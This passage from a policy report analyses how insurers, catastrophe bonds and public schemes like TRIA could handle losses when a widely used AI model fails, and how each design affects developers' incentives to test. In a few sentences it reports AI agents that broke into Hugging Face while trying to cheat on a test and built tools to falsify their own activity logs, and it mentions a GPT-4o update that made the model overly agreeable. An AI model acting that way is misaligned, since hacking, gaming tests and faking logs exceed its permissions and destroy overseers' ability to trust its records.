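A third comparison is hypothetical. In 2018 Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated what would happen if one of the three largest cloud companies went offline in the United States for three to six days:

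| Event | Economic loss | Insured loss | Share insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft) | $5.4 billion | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion | 10% to 20% |
| NotPetya, 2017 (worldwide) | About $10 billion | About $3 billion | About 30% |
| Hypothetical cloud outage of three to six days | $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion | $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion | About 20% |

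The CrowdStrike figures come from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, so it benefits if buyers think outages are expensive. The figures cover only very large American companies, and worldwide losses would be higher. CyberCube's early estimate of insured losses, $400 million to $1.5 billion, covered a wider market but was in a similar range. The $10 billion figure for NotPetya is a White House estimate. Lloyd's hosts many insurers that sell cyber policies, and its figures are old enough to understate how much businesses now depend on the cloud.

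Insurers paid only a small part of the CrowdStrike losses because large companies' policies had high retentions, waiting periods, and limits that were low relative to their losses. In NotPetya, most of the insured loss fell on property policies that did not mention cyberattacks, which led to years of litigation. NotPetya is the more worrying precedent for AI because most insurance cover for AI also comes from policies that don't mention it.

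At $20 billion, the failure in the worked example would cost twice as much as NotPetya. If insurance covered 10% to 30% of it, as in these three cases, insurers would pay between $2 billion and $6 billion. With 6,000 working backups, the economic loss from an outage would fall to $9.2 billion, and insurers would pay about $1.8 billion of it at a 20% share. A hidden defect could cause a larger economic loss, because a backup wouldn't switch on, and could also cost insurers more, because liability policies might pay claims they hadn't expected.

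These comparisons suggest that private insurers could survive a model failure at today's level of cover, because deployers would bear 70% to 90% of the loss. Public schemes that encourage or require full cover would protect deployers much better, but they would also raise the insurance system's loss from $2 billion or $6 billion to $20 billion.

### The $100 billion scenario and the money available

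The best-known estimate for an AI catastrophe is much higher. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. They assume the $100 billion for illustration and don't calculate it from a number of deployers or a particular failure. In the worked example's terms, it would take 50,000 deployers losing $2 million each, or 10,000 losing $10 million each.

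In the press, Rosanes accurately calls the number "a risk scenario, not a forecast", while PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* presents it as an estimate. A large number helps AIUC, which sells AI insurance, because it frightens buyers and strengthens the case for a government backstop above private cover.

The step from $100 billion to several trillion is the weaker part of the argument. Trout and colleagues expect most of the damage to come from insurers withdrawing cover, businesses abandoning AI, new regulation and investors pulling out. They compare this with the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. By their figures, in 2026 dollars, those attacks caused about $56 billion in direct losses of life and property and about $150 billion in total, which is less than three times the direct loss. For a $100 billion AI disaster to cause even $2 trillion in total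 losses, the multiple would have to be 20.

They have a reason to expect a larger multiple. Investment in AI accounted for a large part of American economic growth in 2025, and AI companies accounted for most of the stock market's gains since ChatGPT appeared, so a loss of confidence could do more harm than it did to airlines and builders in 2001. But such an investment bust might happen without any model failure, and no insurance policy would cover most of the losses. Lloyd's estimated in 2023 that a cyberattack on payment systems could cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years, but that figure also measures lost output, only a small part of which would become insurance claims.

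Whether the industry could pay for a given loss depends on which sum of money one compares it with:

| Loss | Compared with worldwide cyber premiums (about $16 billion a year) | Compared with worldwide reinsurance capital (about $735 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 13% | 0.3% |
| $20 billion | 125% | 2.7% |
| $100 billion | 625% | 13.6% |

The capital figure dates from mid-2025 and comes from Aon, which earns commission from arranging reinsurance. The same capital has to pay for hurricanes, earthquakes and every other large disaster, and reinsurers would never commit all of it to one risk, so a $100 billion loss would be less manageable than it looks beside the total. Reinsurers would also have to pay much of the insured loss from any physical damage that an AI catastrophe caused.

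A $20 billion loss would exceed the world's annual cyber premiums, but that doesn't mean insurers couldn't cover it. Property insurers routinely promise to pay far more for a single hurricane than they collect in premiums for it in a year. The comparison does show how large a cyber insurer's AI losses could be relative to its ordinary business. An insurer that earned 1% of the world's cyber premiums would collect $160 million a year. If it also had 1% of a fully insured $20 billion loss, it would owe $200 million, before any other claims.

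Trout and colleagues' view of capacity is between the two. They think a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could pay. That is consistent with what insurers paid after Hurricane Katrina, but they had the capital ready then because they had been charging for hurricane coverage for decades. For AI, insurers still mostly exclude failures at the developer or keep limits in the tens of millions of dollars, so they have the capital but have not yet committed much of it.

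### Why insurers can't yet add up their exposure

Before reinsurers commit more capital, they will want to know how much one failure could cost them. CyberCube sells software that estimates this for cyberattacks, and in its framework for AI, the company explains why the same approach doesn't yet work there. CyberCube has an interest in persuading insurers that they need better models, but it also has reason to know where its data falls short.

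Laux and colleagues sort AI losses into six families of events:

- **Legal exposure from the model's design**, such as copyright claims over its training data.
- **Bad output**, which a person then acts on.
- **Bad decisions**, which an AI agent carries out itself.
- **Physical harm**, for example from a robot or a faulty sensor.
- **Adversarial exploitation**, including deepfake fraud and automated hacking.
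- **Failures in the AI supply chain**, such as outages, compromised models and withdrawals.

Most common-mode failures start in the last family, but their effects often appear in other families, because a compromised model can produce bad output at one deployer and make bad decisions at another. An insurer that recorded each claim by its visible effect might take months to realise that the claims had the same cause.

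Cyber risk modellers can scan a company's public systems from outside to see, for example, which cloud service hosts its website. They can do the same for AI up to a point. According to Laux and colleagues, a scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. It also can't show which internal systems the model can reach, whether staff follow the company's rules, or whether people could take over the model's work.

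The loss can vary greatly depending on how customers use the model. Suppose an insurer knows that 300 of its customers use the same model, but not what they use it for. In a long outage, a customer that uses it only to draft advertisements might lose $10,000, while one that uses it to process every order might lose $2 million. The insurer can therefore say only that it would owe between $3 million and $600 million. Setting aside enough for the higher figure would probably make its policies too expensive, but if it plans for the lower one, a single outage could ruin it.

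Insurers can ask customers about their AI use, but a business may change its AI tools every month, so its answers can soon be out of date. Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers to be wrong or incomplete, because AI use spreads through a company faster than its managers can track it. They think insurers will eventually need to observe AI use from inside the company, with its consent. Many businesses may refuse, or agree only in return for a much lower premium.

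Insurers can start with a grid from CyberCube that has the six families on one side and eleven kinds of policy, from cyber to car liability, on the other. The insurer marks each of the 66 squares as covered, excluded or unclear. This would reveal silent cover and involve staff beyond the cyber specialists, who now handle most AI questions, according to Laux and colleagues. A completed grid can show that a bad update would affect four kinds of policy, but not whether it would cost the insurer $5 million or $500 million. A scenario exercise like the Treasury's annual terrorism data call could begin to supply those amounts.

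Even familiar failures are hard to price. After Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025, CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million. The high end is about 15 times the low end, even though the outage had already happened and cyber insurers had been mapping Amazon's customers for years.

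## Whether the insured event can be defined

Estimating a loss is of little use if the insurer and its customer disagree about whether the policy covers it. Every policy, bond or public programme needs a trigger, which is the condition for payment. There are three main kinds. Under a proven-loss rule, the policyholder must show how much it lost and that something its policy covers caused the loss. Under official certification, a public body decides whether an event qualifies. A parametric trigger pays when a measurement, such as hours of outage, passes a set level, regardless of how much each customer lost.

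### Merck and the meaning of "hostile"

The NotPetya malware reached the drug maker Merck on 27 June 2017 through Ukrainian accounting software. It infected about 10,000 of the company's computers within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed more than $1.4 billion from its property insurers, according to the law firm K&L Gates in *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders Focus Turns to Insurers* (2023).

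Merck's policies covered any physical loss or damage, including corrupted data, that they did not exclude. But they excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack. Most of the insurers refused to pay, arguing that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will.

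In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court rejected that argument. It held that the exclusion required military action and so did not apply to an attack on a civilian company's accounting software, whoever was behind it. Courts read exclusions narrowly, and the insurer has to prove that one applies. Earlier courts had applied similar wording to a fire that a military flare started near Saigon, but not to a Pan Am airliner that hijackers blew up. The trial judge had also said that insurers knew about cyberattacks by states and could have changed their wording.

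By the time of the appeal, eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the parties settled on confidential terms on 3 January 2024, just before oral argument (Bloomberg Law, *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim*, 2024). The leading decision is therefore from one state's intermediate appeals court, and that court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion would cover. The law firm Kennedys argues in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that the outcome is wrong because the court relied on an undefined idea of "traditional" warfare.

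Merck sued in August 2018, so the case lasted almost five and a half years, although nobody doubted that malware had wrecked its computers. AI losses could lead to the same kind of dispute. Rosanes reports in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most cyber policies require an unauthorised human intruder or malicious code that a human deployed. No human directed the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is unclear whether such a policy would cover the victim.

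### The war clauses that Lloyd's required

In August 2022, between the trial judge's ruling and the appeal, Lloyd's told its insurers to state clearly how their cyber policies treated attacks backed by states. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, a model clause dated January 2023, excludes three things:

- losses from a war, which it defines as armed conflict involving physical force;
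- losses from a state's cyber operation carried out as part of a war;
- losses from a state's cyber operation that does major harm to another state's essential services, security or defence.

The third exclusion does not apply to computers outside the country that suffered the harm. Merck's American computers would have stayed covered if NotPetya had counted only as an attack on Ukraine's essential services. But Russia and Ukraine were already in an armed conflict in 2017. If the attack was part of that conflict, the second exclusion would apply, which has no exception for computers elsewhere. Better wording would have narrowed the dispute, but hundreds of millions of dollars would still have depended on the meaning of "part of a war".

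Somebody must also decide who carried out the attack. The January 2023 clause lets both sides use any objectively reasonable evidence. Under the association's *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, the primary factor is the view of the government where the affected computer is located, and the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference until that government decides. Carey Olsen, another law firm, considers this dependence on a public body a problem. A government may take months to name a culprit, or keep quiet for diplomatic reasons. It is also uncertain how long essential services must be impaired before the exclusion applies. Simmons & Simmons points out in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* that nobody has tested this.

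Insurers wrote so many versions of the exclusion for state-backed cyberattacks that Lloyd's sorted them into seven types. From July 2024, Lloyd's barred policies with no adequate clause (Turk, *State backed cyber attack wordings*, 2024). From January 2025, it also barred clauses that kept cover for wartime cyberattacks outside the warring countries, though insurers could still sell that cover expressly. Some Lloyd's insurers had complained that the 2022 rules put them at a disadvantage because competitors outside Lloyd's did not have to follow the rules (DAC Beachcroft, *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions*, 2024).

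For AI, the reference to a computer's location could cause trouble. Suppose a foreign state attacks data centres in Virginia and does major harm to American essential services, and a shipping line in Rotterdam loses its AI model at the same time. The shipping line's cover might depend on whether its requests were going to Virginia or Ireland that day, which it may have no way of knowing.

### Why TRIA's test would exclude an accident

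Certification could avoid lawsuits over whether an event meets the policy's definition. Under *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, the U.S. Treasury secretary must personally decide whether to certify an event as an act of terrorism, and no court can review the decision. This prevents years of litigation by insurers that disagree, but it also means nobody can correct a mistaken refusal to certify.

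TRIA covers only attempts by "an individual or individuals" to coerce the public or the government, so an accidental AI failure would not qualify even if it shut down a power grid. The attack on Hugging Face would not qualify either, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test and are probably not individuals under the law. A criminal who tricks thousands of copies of a model into sending money is an individual, but the theft would not qualify because its aim is money, not coercion. Only a politically motivated attack on a model would have a good chance of qualifying.

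The U.S. Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism. It did not formally decide whether to certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and in 2015 Congress ordered a study of the certification process, which the Treasury carried out. The Treasury's rules now require a public notice within 30 days of the start of a review, but they set no limit on how long the review may take. A small deployer waiting for money to pay its staff would struggle with such an open-ended delay.

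An AI law could drop the condition about coercion. Congress would then need another way to separate a catastrophe from an ordinary software fault, because TRIA makes that distinction mainly by motive.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

A parametric trigger removes both the lawsuit and the official. The best-known warning about its weaknesses comes from the World Bank, which in 2017 sold $320 million of bonds to help poor countries during epidemics and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions that the bonds set out in advance. For a coronavirus, the main ones were:

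- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- at least 250 people had died;
- at least 20 had died in a second country;
- the number of cases was still growing at a required rate.

The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The firm that checked the conditions did not confirm that the outbreak had met them all until 17 April, when there were more than two million confirmed cases worldwide. The bonds and contracts then provided about $196 million for 64 of the poorest countries.

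The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo that killed about 2,300 people between 2018 and 2020. The terms required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda. Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the scheme had served investors better than global health. Money does the most good early in an outbreak, but the conditions held it back until the disease had spread. The World Bank did not issue a second round.

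The bonds did pay when their terms said they would, and easier conditions would have cost more. But a parametric trigger can pay far less than people lose, or pay people who lost little. This mismatch is known as basis risk.

Leung and colleagues suggest that an AI bond could pay out when an outage occurs, a developer reverses an update, a model is suspended, or total claims reach a set amount. They warn that outages and reversals may not correspond closely to insured losses. For example, OpenAI's reversal of the update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable would have met the second condition, but no large insured loss is known to have resulted.

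AI Frontiers proposes combining two triggers. A measured technical failure would move investors' money into escrow, and the money would be paid out once a court had confirmed who was liable. This would guarantee that the money was available when the court ruled, but victims would wait as long as for any other court judgment. AI Frontiers also considers a trigger based on the whole industry's AI losses, which would be faster, but somebody would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

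### An outage and a year of biased hiring advice

Suppose a model stops working for twelve hours, and 10,000 deployers each lose $2,000 an hour, or $24,000 over the whole outage. An ordinary cyber policy with an eight-hour waiting period would cover only the last four hours, so each deployer would have to prove a loss of $8,000, and hiring accountants to do so might cost almost that much.

A parametric policy could pay $2,000 for each hour of an outage after the eighth, using an independent monitor's record. After a 12-hour outage, every deployer would get $8,000 within days. As with the fixed payments in the pandemic plans, a deployer that lost nothing would receive as much as one that lost $300,000. The policy would also have to define an outage. If it required more than half of all requests to fail, it would pay nothing for a day on which 45% failed, though that day might do more damage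 than an outage that qualified.

Suppose an update makes a model score job applicants over 50 slightly lower than younger applicants with the same record. For a year, 2,000 employers follow its advice. Then a journalist notices, rejected applicants sue, and the employers face an average of $1 million each in settlements and legal costs, or $2 billion in total.

No instrument records a CV-screening model's age bias as it happens. A testing firm could send the model pairs of CVs that differ only in age, and the policy could pay out if the scores diverged. But monthly testing would have found the bias in the first month, so the test is more useful for detecting bias early than for triggering payments. It also catches only the faults that somebody thought to look for. A policy with this trigger would also pay employers who were never sued.

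| Rule | Twelve-hour outage | A year of biased hiring advice |
|---|---|---|
| Proven loss | Accurate, but expensive for small claims | Pays for real claims, after long arguments about the cause |
| TRIA's certification test | Not met, because nobody intended coercion | Not met, for the same reason |
| Certification under a new AI law | Adds delay, since nobody disputes the outage | Could settle the cause once for all 2,000 employers |
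| Parametric trigger | Fast, but overpays some and underpays others | Unworkable unless someone already tests for this bias |

### Versions, causes, dates and logs

The outage is easy to define because everyone can see when the model stopped. The hiring case is harder, partly because it is unclear what counts as one model. Developers sell several versions at once and change the systems around a model without changing the model's name. In the 2025 Claude faults, errors in the systems that ran the model made its answers worse. A policy that covered only "version 4" might not cover such a fault.

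Payment can also depend on whether losses from two model versions with the same flaw count as one event or two. If each version causes $600 million of losses and a programme covers losses above $1 billion per event, it pays only if the losses count as one event. After the September 11 attacks, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought over whether the two plane strikes were one event or two. Two events would have doubled a limit of about $3.5 billion. Juries reached different answers for different insurers, whose policies had different wording, and the most the leaseholder could collect was about $4.6 billion.

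The deployer's own changes could also cause the loss. An employer might have told the model to favour "digital natives", which could produce the same bias without any fault in the model. Rerunning the CVs without those instructions, the kind of test that Trout and colleagues suggest, would help to separate the two causes, but both may have contributed. The burden of proof then matters a great deal. In New Jersey, as the Appellate Division explained, the policyholder must show that its loss falls within the cover, and the insurer must show that an exclusion applies. An employer with no records therefore loses if the policy covers "faults in the supplied model", but wins if it covers all AI errors except those the employer caused.

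The date of the event can decide whether there is any cover. Most employment liability policies cover claims made during the policy year, even if the hiring decision came earlier. An insurer that added an AI exclusion at renewal, after the bias began but before anyone sued, might owe nothing. Timing also matters for rejected applicants. In the United States they usually have 180 or 300 days to complain to the federal agency that handles job discrimination, so some of those rejected earliest could be too late.

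The evidence for all of this is mostly in the developer's logs, which may contain trade secrets and other customers' data. Some developers delete business customers' requests within about a month, so a bias that took a year to find would be discovered long after those records were gone. Logs can also be wrong. Rosanes reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days building tools to falsify their own activity records. The same incident is a partial precedent for outside access, because OpenAI brought in two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI did this voluntarily, and an insurance programme could not rely on every developer to do the same.

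### A trial definition

A public programme for AI could define its event like this:

1. The cause is an outage, a defect, a security breach or a government-ordered withdrawal affecting one developer's model or the systems that run it. A defect counts only if examiners can reproduce it without the deployer's own changes. All versions with the same defect count as one model.
2. At least 1,000 deployers under separate ownership suffer insured losses from that cause.
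3. Those losses exceed $1 billion in total.
4. The event begins with the first failed or faulty response, and every later loss from the same cause belongs to that date.
5. A technical board, independent of developers and insurers, certifies the event. It can inspect logs in confidence, and developers must keep them for three years. It gives a provisional answer within 60 days.

The twelve-hour outage has a clear cause and affects enough deployers, but insured losses are only $80 million. The programme would not pay, which seems right because private insurers can cover that amount. If the outage continued and losses kept accumulating at the same rate, they would reach $1 billion after 58 hours. The board would have little to investigate and could certify the event quickly.

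The hiring case is much less clear-cut. Suppose examiners reproduce the bias for 1,400 of the 2,000 employers and attribute the other 600 cases to those employers' instructions. At $1 million each, the losses come to $1.4 billion and the event qualifies. If examiners reproduce it for only 900, the event meets neither the minimum number of deployers nor the $1 billion loss threshold. Those 900 employers would get nothing from the programme, though the model's bias had harmed their applicants just as much. Lowering the minimum to 100 deployers would help a little, and the $1 billion threshold would still exclude small events.

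The total also takes years to become known. If insurers had paid only $200 million by the 60-day deadline, the board would have to estimate the rest, and insurers would have a reason to encourage a high estimate. If the total were close to the threshold, an insurer might settle doubtful claims generously, because a slightly larger total would release public money for all insurers.

The definition also leaves "defect" undefined. A model that scores identical CVs differently by age is clearly defective. A model that prefers graduates of certain universities is harder to classify. It may disadvantage some groups, but an employer might want that preference, and the developer probably never promised to prevent it. To rule on such cases, the board would have to decide questions of discrimination law that courts have argued about for decades.

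Congress could start by covering outages and ordered withdrawals, which have public dates and an obvious cause, and leave defects to private liability insurance until the board has examined some real cases. The programme would work, but it would exclude defects, which are the failures that backups do least to prevent.

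## Whether each design would make frontier developers more careful

Developers can do more than anyone else to prevent hidden defects, because they can test a model before they release it. How much testing they pay for depends partly on who bears the loss when a model fails. In the worked example, a model has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that costs 10,000 deployers a total of $20 billion. Suppose its developer could halve that chance by spending another $50 million a year on testing. The expected loss would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million, so the testing would save society twice what it costs.

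The developer, however, gains only in proportion to the share of the loss it bears. If that share is *s*, its yearly saving is

*s* × Δ*p* × *L*

where Δ*p* is the fall in the yearly chance of failure and *L* is the loss. Here the saving is *s* × $100 million. On this ground alone, the developer would pay for the testing only if it bore more than half of the loss, or $10 billion.

### What testing is worth to the developer

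Suppose the developer's contracts cap its total liability to all customers at $1 billion. It then bears a twentieth of the loss and saves $5 million a year by testing. It would still pay $4 million for a precaution that halved the risk. The choice of design matters for precautions that cost between $5 million and $100 million, which are worth taking but the developer would skip.

Insurance that deployers buy for themselves doesn't change this figure, because the cap applies to their insurers too. Weil and Arnold (2025) made a similar point to a working group advising California on AI, arguing that insurance without liability will not make companies bear the costs they cause.

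Under a copy of TRIA, commercial policyholders, including the developer, repay the government through surcharges, but the developer's share is tiny. If it paid $50 million a year for the covered kinds of insurance, its surcharges after a failure would total about $2.7 million, and avoiding them would add only $13,500 a year to the value of testing. If Congress instead let the Treasury recover its $9.6 billion from the developer regardless of the contracts, testing would save the developer $48 million. Counting the $1 billion it already owes, the saving would be $53 million, which is barely enough to justify the cost of testing.

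The pandemic plans would give the developer no stronger reason to be careful. Under the 2020 bill, insurers would still pay $2.9 billion and could seek the capped $1 billion from the developer, so testing would still save the developer about $5 million. If the government paid deployers directly and took over none of their claims, many deployers would have little left to sue for, and the saving could fall towards zero. If the government had a right to recover its $17.1 billion from the developer, the saving would rise to at least $85 million.

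With equal nuclear-style assessments, the developer at fault pays $4.4 billion, so testing saves it $22 million. Its four competitors bear most of the loss, so they get most of the benefit of testing. Slow collection weakens the incentive further. If the developer paid its $3.9 billion assessment at $600 million a year, and discounted later payments by 8% a year, testing would save it only about $17 million. Dividing the assessments by revenue would strengthen the incentive for the largest companies. A developer with 40% of the industry's revenue would pay $8.3 billion after its own failure and save $41.5 million by testing, which is still less than the testing would cost.

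The five developers together bear the whole $20 billion, though. If all their models carry the same risk and all five agree to test, each spends $50 million and saves $100 million, of which $22 million comes from its own testing and $78 million from its competitors' testing. No developer would test alone, but all five would gain from a rule requiring everyone to test. This is the best argument for adding common safety standards to a nuclear-style pool.

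An insurance premium that varies with the developer's own risk restores the full $100 million incentive to test. If the developer had to insure the whole $20 billion, testing would cut the part of its premium that covers expected losses from $200 million to $100 million, provided the insurer noticed the improvement and believed in it. If the insurer gave credit for only half of the reduction in risk, the developer would save $50 million, just enough to cover the cost of testing.

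Catastrophe bonds could give developers a strong incentive to reduce risk, even with much less cover. AI Frontiers assumes that the coupon on an AI catastrophe bond would be five to seven times the expected loss. For a $1 billion bond that pays out if the model fails, halving the risk would cut the yearly coupon from $50–70 million to $25–35 million. A developer with $2 billion of these bonds would save at least $50 million a year if its testing halved the risk and investors believed the results. AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of bond cover a condition of a developer's licence.

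### Customers, rivals and rescues

Developers also lose business when their models fail. Testing pays if a failure would cost the developer at least $10 billion. The developer owes $1 billion under its contracts, so it would have to lose another $9 billion in business. According to Trout, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, and $9 billion is 3% of that. A large developer could plausibly lose that much after a failure at 10,000 customers, which would give it enough reason to test under any insurance arrangement.

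Trout's theory therefore supports compulsory insurance less strongly for common-mode failures than for disasters that harm outsiders. Trout's examples of accidents that harm customers include one that closely resembles a common-mode failure, in which a bug in an AI coding agent shuts down a major technology platform.

However, customers can't punish a developer for defects they don't notice. They notice an outage within minutes, but they may not be able to tell a model that misreads one renewal date in 500 from its competitors until lawsuits are filed. Trout reports that companies tend to take too little care when buyers know little about a product's safety, and that some liability helps in that case. Companies may also neglect safety when customers have few alternatives. The case for changing developers' incentives is therefore stronger for hidden defects than for outages.

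Bankruptcy limits the effect of any liability rule. Even with unlimited liability, testing would save a start-up with $5 billion of assets at most $25 million. In 2025 Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay an unexpected $20 billion, that smaller AI companies probably couldn't, and that OpenAI's position was unclear. Anthropic was then among the doubtful cases, but the $131 billion it had in October 2026 has removed most of that doubt. But even $131 billion would cover only 13% of a $1 trillion disaster.

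When a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets, which gives them more reason to take care than the assets alone would. According to research that Trout describes, the effect depends on what the company fears most. A profitable company that only a huge lawsuit could ruin may be very careful, while one that is running out of money may cut safety spending to survive the year.

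A developer that expects a government rescue has less reason to be careful. With full liability and a 60% chance of a rescue, testing saves the developer $40 million instead of $100 million, so it no longer covers its cost. The chance of a rescue presumably rises with the number of businesses that depend on the model, so the incentive to test could be weakest for the models whose failure would do the most harm.

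Competition can make care more expensive for a developer. If the extra testing delays each new model by two weeks, and customers worth $30 million a year in profit go to competitors in the meantime, testing now costs the developer $80 million. It must then bear more than 80% of the loss for testing to be profitable. Society loses little from the delay, because those customers still get a model from another company. Trout concludes that accurate premiums alone can't fix this, since a developer would still compare the cost of safety with the profit from being first. An insurer could help by refusing to cover any developer without a minimum level of testing, because no developer could then gain an advantage by skipping it.

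Some safety work also benefits competitors. If the $50 million paid for research that halved the risk of all five developers' models, society would save $500 million a year. Even a developer that bore the full cost of its own failures would gain only $100 million of that. It would have reason to pay for this project, but not for one that cost $150 million. Subsidies or joint research would address this problem more directly than insurance.

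### The deployer's backup

Deployers can take precautions too. Suppose a backup model costs a deployer $5,000 a year and would reduce its loss in an outage from $2 million to $200,000. At a 1% yearly chance of an outage, the backup saves an average of $18,000 a year. A deployer whose policy pays at most $200,000 gets all of that saving. If the policy instead covers the full loss and offers no discount for backups, the deployer saves nothing and has no financial reason to buy a backup. If the deployer had to bear 30% of any loss, it would save $5,400 a year, slightly more than the backup costs.

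Backups also make testing less valuable against outages. With 6,000 working backups, the loss from an outage falls from $20 billion to $9.2 billion. Testing that halves the risk then saves society only $46 million a year, less than it costs. The backups cost $30 million a year and save $108 million. Deployers may therefore be able to provide the cheapest protection against outages, and a scheme that made developers pay every deployer in full could discourage them from keeping backups. Backups do little against a hidden defect, and testing is still worthwhile there. Trout's theory mostly leaves out accidents that both sides can help to prevent, so it offers little guidance on how to divide the loss between them.

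### Evidence from terrorism insurance

The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk* (2015) explains how TRIA could weaken precautions. Because the government would recover its money from all commercial policyholders, owners of high-risk buildings pay less for insurance than their risk would justify, so they save too little on insurance by moving to a safer area or improving security. But the office found hardly any evidence of how much this had changed owners' behavior, and it noted that businesses struggle to assess the benefits of precautions anyway because the risk of terrorism is so uncertain.

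The evidence about insurers is slightly better. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011), in *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, used policy data from hundreds of American firms to compare how insurers diversified their terrorism risks, which have a federal backstop, and their property risks, which do not. Insurers diversified much less for terrorism, which the study calls "tentative evidence for moral hazard".

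The same thing could happen with AI. An insurer that has already used up its deductible under a copy of TRIA would bear only $400,000 of the loss on another $2 million policy for the same model, so it would have much less reason to limit how many customers it accepted on that model. The free backstop could increase the accumulation that makes a failure so expensive.

The Government Accountability Office's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* estimated that the subsidy in TRIA could be worth anything from nothing, if people expect the government to recover everything it pays, to $1.6 billion a year, if they expect it to recover none of it. The higher figure assumes that private reinsurers would charge about 2.5% a year for roughly $65 billion of cover, as they did for much smaller amounts in other countries. The GAO doubted that politicians would go through with a very large surcharge after an attack.

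They did not estimate how much businesses without terrorism cover subsidise those that have it. That subsidy matters more for incentives than the cost to taxpayers does. In *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (2020), the Congressional Budget Office expects the programme to save the government money on average. An AI programme could also cover its costs without improving safety if the people who repaid the money had no influence over the model.

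### Evidence from nuclear power

Price-Anderson caps nuclear operators' liability, and economists have tried to measure how much the cap is worth to them. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell published the first formal estimate in 1990, which was up to $33 million a year per reactor in 2001 dollars. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

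Anthony Heyes later warned in the policy magazine Regulation (2002) against trusting either figure, including his own. The method uses what insurers charge for the cover operators buy to estimate what they would charge for the rest. This makes sense only if insurers know the true chance of a disaster, and Heyes points out that nobody does. Early AI premiums will have the same weakness. They will reflect what insurers believe and what competition allows them to charge, but they won't show whether the yearly chance of a model failure is 1% or 0.1%.

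The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter from a 2008 study, used government estimates of accident risk instead and put the subsidy at only about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The figure is hard to check, because the office puts the chance of a $500 billion accident at three in 100 million years, which would account for only $15,000 of it. Earth Track, a group critical of energy subsidies, considers the subsidy significant and notes that Japan's official estimate of Fukushima's cost was more than 15 times the largest sum the American pool could raise. If an American accident cost that much, the whole industry would bear less than 7% of the loss.

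It is even less clear whether the cap has made reactors less safe. Heyes quotes the economist Ralph Winter, who testified in a Canadian court case that limited liability must raise the risk of an accident but that nobody could say by how much. Heyes adds that operators still have reason to be careful, because an accident would do enormous damage to their own plant and regulators can stop them from skimping on safety.

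Both protections are weaker for AI. A defective model doesn't destroy the data centre it runs on, and a developer can often correct it and return to business within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. No American agency licenses and inspects frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does reactors. A liability cap, which did little harm in the nuclear industry, could therefore do more harm in AI.

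### When insurers act as regulators

Trout says insurance has two opposite effects on safety. It makes customers less careful (moral hazard), but it also gives the insurer a reason to prevent losses by inspecting customers, refusing dangerous ones, charging careful ones less or paying for safety research. Harm falls only if the insurer's efforts reduce it by more than the customers' carelessness increases it. Trout argues that this can happen only where customers were already taking too little care, and that the result then depends on the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works.

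*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives examples where insurance seems to have made firms more careful. In the 1910s, American states made employers liable for workplace injuries. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Nuclear insurers inspect plants and rate their safety, and serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%. Technology and government regulation were improving too, so we can't tell from these figures how much insurers contributed. Trout also cites a 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce harm where firms could otherwise escape their debts through bankruptcy.

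The mutual that Trout proposes for frontier developers would also set safety standards for its members. It would have a strong motive to do so, because in the pool example the members jointly save $100 million when any one of them tests. American law already exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but not from the rules on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily shut out a new developer. If developers didn't form a mutual, the government could require them to have insurance and make insurers offer it through a joint company.

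Trout would bar developers from meeting such a requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. A captive gives the developer no independent inspector, but the developer still has a financial incentive to test. A parent that can pay a $20 billion claim still bears the whole loss and saves $100 million by testing. The ban is most useful when the developer is overconfident, or when the captive holds too little money to pay claims.

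### What cyber insurance suggests

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would do this work. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they find that insurers did little to make their customers safer in more than two decades of cyber insurance.

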